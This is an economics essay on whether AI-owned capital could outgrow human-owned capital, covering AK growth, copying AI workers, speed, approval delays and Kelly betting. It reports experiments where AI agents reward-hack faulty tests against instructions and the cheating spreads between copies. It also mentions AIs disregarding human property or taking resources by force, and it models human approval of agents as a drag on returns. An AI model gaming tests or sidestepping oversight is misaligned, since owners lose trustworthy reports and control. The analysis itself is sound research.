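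Returns to capital might hold up even if humans still do a few tasks. In the model by Korinek and Suh, automation can release so many workers that some have to do work machines can already do. Wages then fall to what a machine earns for the same work, and the economy behaves like an AK economy, in which returns to capital don't diminish, before automation is complete. This phase can end. In one simulation, wages collapse after a burst of automation, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a less reversible process, in which accumulating data and capital keeps widening the range of tasks machines can do. Capital comes to dominate production even though capital and labour complement each other at any given level of automation. However, output in that model becomes infinite in finite time, which is impossible with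 limited energy.

People may also want some things because a person makes them, such as a live concert, the usual example. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, considers an economy where machines can replicate human production but human labour does not disappear. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), a follow-up to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, shows that even a mild taste for goods and services provided by people could keep labour's share high. Once people have plenty of machine-made goods, they may value another concert ticket more than a doubling of those goods.

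Demand for human musicians helps workers only if the owners of wealth buy tickets. Even if consumers spent most of their money on musicians, machines could still build machines at a constant rate. Forethought notes that once capital can build capital, a single person who keeps accumulating it and always wants more of what it provides could drive capital's share of income to 100%. Its example is a philanthropist who uses capital to create happy artificial minds, but an AI that owns capital and always wants more computing would fit equally well.

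### A human economy beside an AI economy

Growiec and colleagues also consider people and autonomous AI systems both accumulating capital. They assume that output requires physical capital, including computers and robots, and the thinking that directs it, and that transformative AI can do all the essential thinking. AI software then becomes so plentiful that its share of income falls toward zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of the machines it runs on. An AI system that only sold its work would therefore earn a tiny share, and would have to buy hardware to earn a larger one.

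As long as the AI systems respect human property, they and humans both keep building capital. Growiec and colleagues expect the AI share of physical capital to approach 100% while the human economy stagnates. People might become more equal to one another, because the human economy would still depend on human work. They add that competition for energy, land or minerals could lead AI systems to stop respecting human property.

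The main result of this scenario comes from its assumptions. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave saving and preferences unspecified, so nothing in the model makes AI systems save more. Humans fall behind because they run their own machines and use AI only as a tool, if at all. If human owners could put the same AI systems in charge of their robots, both sides would earn the same return, and the AI share would rise only if AI systems saved more or lost less.

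A separate AI economy would also have to finance its own growth. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from physical capital and artificial labour cover all the investment that further automation needs. Until then, automation depends partly on workers' savings, which it may be reducing by replacing workers. Automation that slightly lowers output can still make breakaway easier to sustain if it moves enough income from workers to the owners of machines, whose savings pay for further automation. If those owners were AI systems, they would need money from human savers until breakaway but not afterwards.

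### Saving before AI arrives

Returns can be very high without an AK economy if technology improves fast enough. Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* sets σ at 1 and holds total labour constant. When transformative AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI labour replaces all human labour. In the main version, each household receives AI labour in proportion to its wealth on that date and keeps that amount from then on, and interest rates settle at about 35%.

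In Maresca's model, households that expect their wealth to affect how much AI labour they get try to become richer before AI arrives. One-year interest rates start at about 10% or 16%, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival households believe, compared with 3% when wealth has no effect on who gets the AI labour. Households save around 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme. No household gets ahead of the others, because they all start with the same wealth and save the same amount.

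In Maresca's model, an AI owner gains little from being patient. Households discount the future by about 1% a year and have θ = 1, so an owner that spent nothing would grow only about 1 point faster than they do, even with interest at 35%. The wealth an owner holds when AI arrives matters much more, and people currently hold nearly all wealth. This conclusion depends on nobody being able to build more AI labour later. Maresca leaves that possibility to future research, but in an AK economy, building more AI labour is the main way for a small owner to grow.

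### Which advantages need an AK economy

If AIs reinvest all their returns, their capital keeps growing faster than human-controlled capital when wages are too small to add much to human savings. This is the case in an AK economy, where output is proportional to capital, and would also be the case in a fully automated economy that had run short of land. If labour stays scarce and people save part of their wages, the AI share of capital levels off.

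Copying and speed depend more directly on steady returns. A thousand copies of a good engineer need equipment, energy and customers, and if any of these is scarce, each copy adds less than the one before. If AI can do every job, copying helps make the economy AK, but then it raises returns for every owner who can use the same systems. A company that reinvests its profits ten times a year benefits from that speed only while worthwhile projects remain. If returns fall as it invests, it reaches the same limit as a slower company, but sooner.

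Better investment strategies can make AI-controlled capital grow faster than human-controlled capital even outside an AK economy, because the gap between the two depends only on the difference between their growth rates. The advantage lasts as long as other investors can't copy the strategies and they still work with a much larger fund.

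## Copying skilled AI workers and managers

A company that needs a hundred good engineers has to find them, outbid other employers and wait while they learn how the company works. If an AI system can do the job, the company needs only one trained model and enough computer chips to run a hundred copies at once. Each copy starts with all the original's skill, so another skilled worker costs only the computing it uses.

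Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* extends this from workers to teams and managers. A firm could copy a whole team whose members already work well together and give it a thousand projects at once. Google's chief executive can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. A firm could also afford to teach a model far more than it would teach a single person, because it could spread the cost over thousands of copies. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

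Copying skilled AI workers and managers raises the return for anyone who can run the copies, so it makes AI-controlled capital grow faster than human-controlled capital only if human owners cannot rent or run them, or have to pay more to do so.

### Training once and running many copies

The research group Epoch AI argues that copying brings increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. An owner with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so that each copy gets more done with the same computing power.

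The argument rests on two assumptions. Let T be the computing used to train a model and I the computing used to run it. With a given model, doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. An owner can also trade one kind of computing for the other: with T cut to a tenth, output stays the same if I rises by a factor of 10^c. Together these give

output ∝ I × T^c

Epoch's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c = 1, an owner who doubles both T and I gets four times the output from twice the computing. If c = 0.5, the owner gets 2.8 times the output.

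Growth would speed up in an economy where AI systems made the chips, because more chips would allow better models, which would produce chips even faster. With c = 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the number of chips and the amount of training both double. Epoch's version of this economy ignores wear and assumes all output goes into more chips.

The increasing returns can't continue forever. Owners can shift computing power between training a model and running it only within a limited range, often a few factors of ten. Every product also takes some minimum amount of computing, and beyond some point more training no longer improves performance on a given task. Epoch therefore expects increasing returns to last for some number of doublings.

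Falling prices could end these gains sooner. The formula measures output, and Epoch notes that rising output may lower prices and dampen the gains. Suppose a software company doubles its chips and produces four times as much software. If the price halves, its revenue only doubles, so each chip earns what it did before. If the price falls by three quarters, its revenue doesn't grow at all.

Increasing returns also favour whoever is already largest. With c = 1, an owner with ten times as many chips gets ten times as much out of each one. AI-controlled capital that started with 1% of all wealth would therefore be at a disadvantage to the human-owned companies that have most of the chips today. A small owner could avoid this by renting a model someone else trained. But renting gives only proportional returns, since twice the money rents twice as many copies, and human customers can rent them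 too.

### How large a firm of copies could grow

Large firms tend to become inefficient because information gets lost as it passes between people, managers can't watch everything, and employees pursue their own careers. Patel expects AI copies to avoid much of this because they could pass on everything they know and would all work toward the firm's goal. A LessWrong post, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, goes further, arguing that a company could grow to any size without becoming inefficient, since it could always make another copy to handle more work. The fastest-growing company would then expand from market to market until it owned everything worth owning.

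The post assumes that everyone has the same AI and uses it to earn the highest possible return. The winner gets ahead through early luck or a larger starting fortune, and its shareholders are the people whose money it invested. If the argument is right, wealth would become extremely concentrated, but human-controlled capital as a whole would not necessarily lose its share.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer a formal model of how large such firms would grow. They separate competence, which is how well an agent does its own tasks, from coordination, which is how well it works with others. In their main example, output per worker peaks when a firm has

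1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

workers. A coordination score of 0.75 gives a best size of 6, a score of 0.9 gives about 17, and a score of 0.99 gives 174. Above 1, output per worker keeps rising however large the firm becomes. Competence doesn't appear in the formula, so a firm of brilliant copies that coordinate poorly does best by staying small.

The example has fourteen people (six coders, six writers and two coordinators), and running a copy of the AI costs 1. Without AI, they form two firms of seven, in which coders and writers earn 4.15 and coordinators earn 2.41. The arrival of AI changes this in different ways depending on what it does well:

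| AI's abilities | Firms that form | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| About as good as the average person at everything | AI-only firms of about seven copies, alongside human firms | All keep their jobs; pay falls to 2.90 for specialists and 1.30 for coordinators |
| Better than anyone at coding and writing, but no better at coordinating | AI firms still have about seven members, some of them human coordinators | Specialists move to human-only teams in a smaller market |
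| Coordination above 1, with modest skill at coding and writing | One giant AI firm supplies the large market; human-only and mixed firms share the small one | Specialists keep their jobs; some coordinators lose theirs |

In Imas and colleagues' model, even the giant firm makes no profit, because they assume that rivals could enter whenever it charged more than its costs. Its cost savings go to customers as lower prices. Its capital earns the same return as capital elsewhere, so the firm has no extra income to help it outgrow other owners. Without that assumption, a giant firm could charge more and grow faster, but the extra profit would still go to its shareholders. Imas and colleagues note that in practice, regulation, limited capacity and competition between AI providers would probably prevent such a firm from taking over.

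Current AI systems seem to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite a September 2026 analysis by Toby Ord, in which a team's output grew as its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce three to five times as much. This leaves out the value of finishing sooner. They also cite OpenAI's Noam Brown, who attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

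Whether a team of AI agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. Fortune (2025) reported that a team with a central coordinator did 80% better than a single agent at financial analysis, while a team without a coordinator did 57% better. However, a team also uses more computing than a single agent. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* found that adding agents could greatly improve results on work that splits into parallel parts, but often helped little or made results worse when each step depended on the one before. Both reports concern models from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

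### Copies share their mistakes

Copies of a model also have the same weak points. In the example by Imas and colleagues, each coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and each writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence depends mostly on its weaker skill, so a coder alone has a competence of only 1.8, and so would a thousand copies of that coder. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5. Human teams can therefore beat an AI that is better than the average person. An owner can reduce this weakness by running several different models or by training copies to specialize.

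Shared mistakes also slow the growth of wealth. Suppose an owner divides a fortune equally among 100 managers every January, and each has a 5% chance per year of making a mistake that halves its share. If the mistakes are independent, about five managers make one each year, and the owner loses around 2.5%. If the managers are copies that all make the same mistake at once, the owner loses half the fortune about once every 20 years and nothing in the other years. The average yearly loss is the same, but the owner's long-run growth is about 0.9 percentage points a year lower with the copies, because a large loss leaves less to compound. An AI owner that trusted only copies of itself would face this risk, while people could spread their money across different models and human managers.

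Bad behaviour can also pass from one copy to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid told them not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

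Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that could see what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

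Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that hadn't). The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after seeing an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. All the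 tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often managers of a real business would fake their results.

Still, Vaid's experiments are evidence against Patel's expectation that copies inside a firm would all serve the firm's goal. Most of the teams were copies of one model with the same instructions, and they broke a rule that every one of them had received. An AI system that ran its businesses through copies of itself could have the same problem. Patel expects a different problem to get worse for human owners, because shareholders would know almost nothing compared with the AI managers running their company. An AI system that managed what it owned would avoid this second problem.

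### Who keeps the gain

If AI copies do the work, their earnings might go to the AI systems, to the owners of the chips, or to customers. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats humans and machines as alike in that both use resources to maintain themselves, supply work, and multiply when they receive more than they need for upkeep. Both also depend on resources in fixed supply, such as land.

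In Korinek's simplest example, people and machines do the same work. Machines multiply until each one earns only its upkeep, which also sets people's pay. If a machine costs $10,000 a year to maintain and does the work of two people, a person earns $5,000. If machines become twice as productive at the same upkeep, that pay falls to $2,500.

If people own all the land, they receive its rent on top of their wages, while machines earn just enough to keep running. Korinek says one could describe such machines as "emancipated but broke". If machines own the land, they receive the rent, and the economy can continue with machines producing for other machines. Human wages and the human population then fall toward zero as machines improve, unless machines have no use for the land and other fixed resources that people live on, or they need something that only human workers can help make.

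Copying alone doesn't determine who owns the land. Korinek's later talk, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), lists ways machines could come to own it: starting out with wealth, being more productive or more patient than people, outwitting them, and using force.

Tom Davidson similarly argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, that even if AI systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them, because more computing hardware can be made quickly. AI systems would then have nothing left to save, and people's income from capital would be much larger than AI income.

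Suppose, for illustration, that human engineers charge $100 an hour. An AI copy does the same work using $2 of electricity an hour and a chip that costs $3 an hour to supply, including a normal return for the chip's owner.

| Situation | Price of an hour's work | Rent for the chip | Electricity | Left for whoever runs the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one owner has the model, and its copies are few | $100 | $3 | $2 | $95 |
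| Anyone can run the model, but chips are scarce | $40 | $38 | $2 | $0 |
| Anyone can run the model, and chips are plentiful | $5 | $3 | $2 | $0 |

Once anyone can run the model, competition lowers the price of the work until the copies earn nothing beyond their costs. While chips are scarce, chip owners receive $35 an hour more than the chips cost to supply. When manufacturers have built enough chips, that extra income disappears and customers pay $5 an hour for engineering. A developer that controlled access to the model could keep part of the gain by charging a fee.

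*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) likewise finds that part of the gain goes to the owners of scarce inputs such as computing infrastructure, energy, land and data. How long chip owners would keep receiving their share depends on whether computing still limits output. In a simulation in Song's *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), the income from owning computing capacity fell from 64 to almost nothing when better technology let the same hardware easily meet demand, but rose from 446 to 607 when computing capacity strictly limited output. People own nearly all chips, land and power stations today, so the income from them would at first go mostly to human-controlled capital.

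A commenter on Davidson's post replied that low pay per copy doesn't make AI systems harmless as a group. By the same reasoning, the commenter argued, monkeys would have nothing to fear from humans, because humans would multiply until they too lived at subsistence. Davidson answered that the wage matters because AI systems on subsistence pay can't save, so they have little spending power. But he accepted that the economy might still be directed toward making and running chips.

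The commenter also compared AI systems to companies, which sometimes earn more than their costs despite competition and invest the difference in growth. Even a small margin would add up across many copies. A billion copies that each cost $5 an hour to run would cost about $44 trillion a year. If they earned 1% more than that and could keep it, they would have $440 billion a year to invest. This would be a large source of savings for AI systems that started with little capital, much as wages are for people now. However, the copies' owners might claim the money first, and any that was invested would earn only the ordinary return.

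The exception is a model that human owners can't use. If only one owner could run the model in the example, that owner would make $95 an hour from each copy, enough to run 19 more. If the owner were an AI system, AI-controlled capital would grow extremely fast for a while. But the added copies would lower the price of engineering, even if no rival ever got the model. The owner would do best to stop adding copies before the price fell to $5 an hour, and could keep making a profit for as long as no one else had the model. To keep growing faster than everyone else, it would need new models, or new kinds of work for the old one, that people still couldn't match.

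## Operating faster than people

AI systems can do many kinds of mental work much faster than people. An owner could use that speed to react first in financial markets, to make business decisions in minutes instead of weeks, or to build factories and power stations sooner. The possible gains vary enormously, and other owners with AI systems can match most of them.

### Reacting first in a market

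Financial markets already reward speed, for example through what economists call latency arbitrage. When news changes what a share is worth, offers to trade at the old price briefly stay open. The first trader to accept one makes a nearly riskless profit at the expense of the trader who was too slow to cancel it.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured what these races are worth. They used the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange. Unlike ordinary market data, which show only successful orders, these messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they also show who lost. The data cover 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's summary of the study, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

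Shares in the largest British companies each had about one race a minute. The most common race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about 20% of all trading. The average race was worth only half a tick, which is half the smallest amount a price can move. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races were worth around $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. Other investors pay for this through slightly worse prices, which cost them about $50 on a $1 million trade. An investor who replaced all their shares once a year would lose about 0.01% of their wealth.

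The profit available from latency arbitrage, estimated at $5 billion a year, doesn't grow with the winner's wealth. A $10 billion fund that won every race and paid nothing for its speed would add 50 percentage points to its return in the first year, while a $1 trillion fund would add half a point. If capital normally earns 5%, receiving $5 billion a year forever is worth the same as a single payment of $100 billion, or roughly 0.02% of the world's wealth. Latency arbitrage is therefore equivalent to a small one-time gain. The estimate leaves out futures, currencies and other markets, but the annual profit would have to be 50 times larger to be worth 1% of the world's wealth.

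No trader could keep all the profit from trading faster. A trader wins by being slightly faster than the next one, so firms keep buying better radio links and chips until the cost uses up much of the profit. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses, so the fastest traders mostly lose to one another. Smarter software would not help much. Light travels only 1.5 to 3 kilometres in the time a typical race takes, so the winner is usually a simple program on special hardware close to the exchange, and human-owned firms already run such programs.

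Exchanges could also end the races to trade first, for example by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and executing them together. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing latency arbitrage would lower the cost of trading by 17%.

### Deciding faster in a business

In most businesses, thinking takes up only part of the time between spending money and earning it back. Suppose decisions take a fraction f of that cycle, and AI makes them k times faster. The whole cycle then runs faster by a factor of

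1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

Speeding up one part of a process saves at most the time that part takes, a limit computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. A furniture maker might need 100 days to turn cash into chairs and the chairs back into cash, with 10 days spent choosing designs, prices and suppliers, and 90 days spent waiting for timber, building the chairs, shipping them and collecting payment. If AI makes the decisions 100 times faster, the cycle still lasts 90.1 days. With the same speedup, a software company that spends 90 of its 100 days thinking would shorten its cycle to 10.9 days.

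| Share of the cycle spent deciding (f) | AI decides 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 times | 1.11 times | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If the furniture maker earns 5% on its money in each cycle, it makes about 18% a year now and would make about 20% with instant decisions. The software company's return would rise from 18% to 167%, but only if customers bought nine times as much software at the same profit margin. If its sales stayed the same, it would need only about a ninth of the capital and would have to invest the rest elsewhere, where it might earn no more than other investors do. In that case, faster decisions would free up capital once but not increase its growth afterwards.

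The formula treats f as fixed, but a fast planner might redesign the process to avoid slow steps. It could order timber before the factory runs out, or test a chair in simulation instead of building ten prototypes. Waiting times would also fall if suppliers and customers used AI to answer faster. A single fast company may therefore gain little at first and more as the businesses around it speed up, but by then its competitors will probably be fast too.

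### How fast factories could build more factories

If machines did all the work, growth would depend on how quickly existing factories, mines and power stations could build new ones. Steelworks need ore, electricity and machinery, and the makers of that machinery need steel. US government tables record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Combining these tables with figures on how much equipment each industry uses and how fast that equipment wears out gives the highest growth rate the economy could sustain if it reinvested all its output.

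With present production methods and robots that cost $30,000 each, a fully automated economy could double in about 14 months if plants ran as hard as they could in a national emergency. If plants never stopped, the doubling time would be about 9 months. Both figures allow for more expensive mining and for average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Other estimates that assume full automation are also around a year.

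Faster or cheaper thinking would hardly change these numbers. A robot working around the clock at $30 an hour would do about $260,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. The computers that replace office workers would pay for themselves even sooner. So robots and computers are a small part of what the economy would have to build, and most of the rest is metal, machinery and buildings. Even if replacing workers took ten times as much spending on robots and computing, the economy would still double in just over two years with plants running their present hours.

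Construction time matters more when the economy grows quickly. If the economy doubles every ten months, a project that ties up materials for two years gives up more than two doublings. Natural resources would also become a problem. Building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth somewhat.

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many restaurants and too few machine-tool makers, and changing that would take several years. Chip factories could also limit growth, because they depend on a few highly specialized machines that take a long time to make. Nobody has yet built a $30,000 robot that can do every physical job.

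An economy that doubled every 14 months would have returns of around 60% a year, but anyone who owned factories would earn them. AI-controlled capital would grow faster than human-controlled capital only if AI systems ran their factories differently. If the two groups had separate economies, and AI systems never stopped their factories while people ran theirs only at the emergency level, AI-controlled capital would grow about 36 percentage points a year faster. It would go from 1% of all capital to half in 13 years, unless people also ran their factories nonstop, which would close the gap.

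### Grid queues and equipment shortages

Industry is growing far more slowly than this in 2026, even where money is plentiful. Rystad Energy's *Demand surges, supply strains* (2026) puts capital spending on data centres at $770 billion in 2025, more than the world invested in finding and producing oil and gas. Yet *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected data centres' electricity use to take until 2030 to double. The agency warned that the expansion was straining grids and disrupting supplies of equipment. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports from the same IEA study that 93 large AI sites would have a capacity of about 50 gigawatts, and that power supply was barely keeping up.

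Much of the delay comes from waiting for equipment and grid connections. According to Rystad Energy, a new transformer takes more than 160 weeks to arrive, gas turbine manufacturers have sold their output three years ahead, and a grid connection takes five to seven years in some important markets. Suppose a data centre needs six months of planning, then five years of waiting for a grid connection, then 18 months of construction. Planning is about 7% of the total, so an AI system that planned instantly would finish only 1.08 times as fast.

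Some of these delays come from rules and procedures. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stuck in connection queues worldwide, including solar farms, batteries and data centres. The agency thinks better grid technology and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them in the near term. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) also describes overstretched planning and regulatory systems, alongside shortages of turbines, transformers and chips.

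Present delays are weaker evidence about the 2030s, because manufacturers can build more transformer factories. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says that investment in removing bottlenecks could push electricity demand above its main projection after 2030. Until then, the delays slow AI-controlled and human-controlled capital alike, because an AI owner waits in the same queue. A fast agent might submit its application or place its turbine order a month before everyone else. That would be worth a lot while turbines are scarce, but it would bring each project forward by only a month.

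### Steps that people insist on

A human owner can let an AI agent act without asking, and the agent then works as fast as it would with its own capital. Speed therefore gives AI-controlled capital a lasting advantage only where people add steps that an AI owner would skip, most obviously approval.

Suppose a business cycle takes time T when nobody has to approve anything, and the owner takes time a to answer each request. If the agent has to ask in a fraction q of cycles, and the business stands still while it waits, the owner's return is

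r ÷ (1 + q × a ÷ T)

where r is the return without approvals. The table uses a return of 20% and an owner who takes a day to answer.

| Length of a cycle | How often the agent asks | Human owner's return | Growth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Every cycle | 18.2% | 1.8 points |
| 10 days | One cycle in 20 | 19.9% | 0.1 points |
| 1 hour | Every cycle | 0.8% | 19.2 points |
| 1 hour | One cycle in 100 | 16.1% | 3.9 points |
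| 1 hour | One cycle in 1,000 | 19.5% | 0.5 points |

For the furniture maker, a day's wait hardly matters. An owner who insisted on approving every step of an hourly business would lose almost the whole return, and AI systems that started with 1% of all capital would reach half in about 24 years. If the agent asked once in 100 cycles, that would take nearly 120 years. (The calculation probably overstates the gap, since an agent can usually get on with other work while it waits.)

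Requiring approval for a fixed fraction of decisions lowers returns more as agents get faster. If a cycle took one minute, asking for approval once in 1,000 cycles would cut the return from 20% to about 8%. An owner could avoid this by setting a fixed number of approvals per year instead. Twelve reviews a year that each stopped the business for a day would lower a 20% return by about 0.7 percentage points, however fast the agent was. Checking the accounts afterwards, while the agent kept working, would cause no delay.

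Owners have good reasons to keep some approvals. Mistakes and theft can cost more than a day's delay, and an owner who gave up every check would risk losing control of the wealth. But supervision also costs money. If an agent ran hourly cycles and its owner reviewed it monthly, it would complete about 700 cycles between reviews.

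## Better investment strategies and what markets do to them

AI-controlled capital could also grow faster if AI systems judge investments better than people do, even if they act no more quickly. How much faster depends on how much an investor risks on each judgement and on who takes the other side of the trade.

### How much to bet

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and anyone can bet on it at even odds. Each dollar staked on heads earns 20 cents on average, so betting everything on every flip gives the highest average wealth. It also ruins nearly everyone who tries it, because a single tails takes all they have. The average is high only because a few lucky bettors would end up with enormous fortunes.

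Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how much to bet for the fastest long-run growth. If a bettor stakes a fraction f of their wealth, a win multiplies the wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Since the results of successive bets multiply, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm:

growth per bet = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

where p is the chance of winning. At even odds, growth is highest when f = 2p − 1, which is 20% for this coin. A bettor with $100 who follows the Kelly rule stakes $20, then $24 after a win or $16 after a loss. The table shows what happens to $25 over 300 flips if exactly 60% of them come up heads.

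| Share of wealth bet on each flip | Growth per flip | Value of $25 after 300 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $2,279 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $10,504 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $12 |
| 50% | −3.4% | less than 1 cent |

Someone who knows the odds exactly can still lose nearly everything by betting too much. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance or economics students and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin that landed heads 60% of the time. Winnings were capped at $250. In simulations, a player who always bet between 10% and 20% of their money reached the cap about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the participants reached it, and 28% went bust. Eighteen participants staked everything on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at least once.

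A disciplined AI investor could therefore grow its capital faster than many people who know as much as it does. But the Kelly rule is a simple formula that any human owner can follow or automate, so this part of the advantage is easy to match.

### When investors bet against one another

The experimenters paid even odds however much anyone won. In a market, the odds depend on what other investors believe. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, considered tickets that pay $1 if an event happens. If everyone follows the Kelly rule, a ticket's price equals the average of the investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Each investor's wealth is then multiplied by

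believed chance ÷ price

for whichever outcome occurs. If heads and tails tickets both cost 50 cents, someone who believes heads has a 60% chance gains 20% on heads (0.6 ÷ 0.5) and loses 20% on tails (0.4 ÷ 0.5).

Everyone faces the same price, so it cancels when one investor's wealth is divided by another's. Only the accuracy of their beliefs remains. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, give the result for investors A and B whose beliefs stay fixed:

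average growth of ln(A's wealth ÷ B's wealth) = D(B) − D(A)

D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far a belief is from the truth. For an event with true chance q and believed chance b,

D = q × ln(q ÷ b) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − b))

A correct belief has a D of zero.

Suppose the true chance of heads is 60%, the AI believes it is 60%, and people believe it is 50%. The AI's D is zero. For people, D is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or 0.020, so the growth gap is 0.020 per bet. By the earlier formula, an AI that starts with 1% of all wealth needs about 228 bets to reach parity. At ten such bets a year, the growth gap would be 20 percentage points a year and parity would take 23 years. At one bet every trading day, parity would take less than a year.

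These are averages, and luck matters for a long time. After 228 bets, the AI would still hold less than 5% of the wealth about one time in six.

The gap also shrinks quickly as people's beliefs improve, because D depends roughly on the square of the error. Parity would take about 900 bets if people believed 55% instead of 50%, and over 22,000 if they believed 59%. A large growth gap therefore requires people to bet a lot of money on badly wrong beliefs about things that come up often. A ten-point error on a daily bet would be extraordinary in a heavily traded market.

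*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested the theory on agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Three agents bet against one another for 40 rounds. One saw a relevant fact clearly, while the other two saw it through sensors that were wrong 10% and 25% of the time. In all five runs, the agent with the clear view ended with at least 99.9% of the money. Its information advantage over the next-best agent was about 0.33 per round, roughly 16 times the gap in the coin example, so the result is weak evidence of how fast wealth would move in a real market.

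Qian's agents also bet too much. In another set of runs, two agents with identical information should have ended equally rich, but they did so in only two of the four runs that could be scored. The agents tended to stake everything at once, so one wrong guess could eliminate an agent permanently.

### When the most accurate investors end up with everything

Economists have long argued that markets move wealth to investors with accurate beliefs, a claim called the market selection hypothesis. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that it holds under certain conditions. If investors are equally patient and at least one has correct beliefs, those whose beliefs stay wrong end up with nothing.

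Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine patience and accuracy in a single number:

survival index = ln β − D

Here β is the weight an investor gives to a benefit one period from now, so ln β is about −ρ, where ρ is the impatience rate from Ramsey's conjecture. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses their whole share. Greater patience can offset less accurate beliefs. With one bet a year like the coin, an investor who believes the probability is 50% and has a ρ of 1% has the same index as one who correctly believes it is 60% and has a ρ of 3%. An AI owner that was both more patient and more accurate would gain from both.

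The proofs depend on complete markets, in which investors can bet for or against every possible outcome. In an incomplete market, an accurate investor can lose ground, as an example from Blume and Easley shows. Two equally patient investors can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One knows this, and the other wrongly believes that it triples. The optimist saves more because of the higher expected return, and the accurate investor has no way to bet against the mistake. In ten periods, the accurate investor's share of their combined wealth falls from half to under 2%. Real markets are incomplete in many ways (it is hard to bet against most private companies, for instance), so an AI system could know that people were wrong and be unable to profit from it.

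Another condition is that the economy does not grow without limit. If it does, as it would in an AK economy, the strength of people's preference for steady consumption, θ, helps determine who survives. An accurate AI owner could then fall behind a less accurate one that was more willing to postpone spending.

Investors' lifetimes can also limit how much they profit from better beliefs. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) describes a market in which people die and newcomers replace them. Rich people who were right in the past set the prices, and those with more accurate beliefs die before they can profit much from them. An AI owner that did not die could wait for its better beliefs to pay off. A pension fund or a family trust could do the same if its managers shared those beliefs and kept to them.

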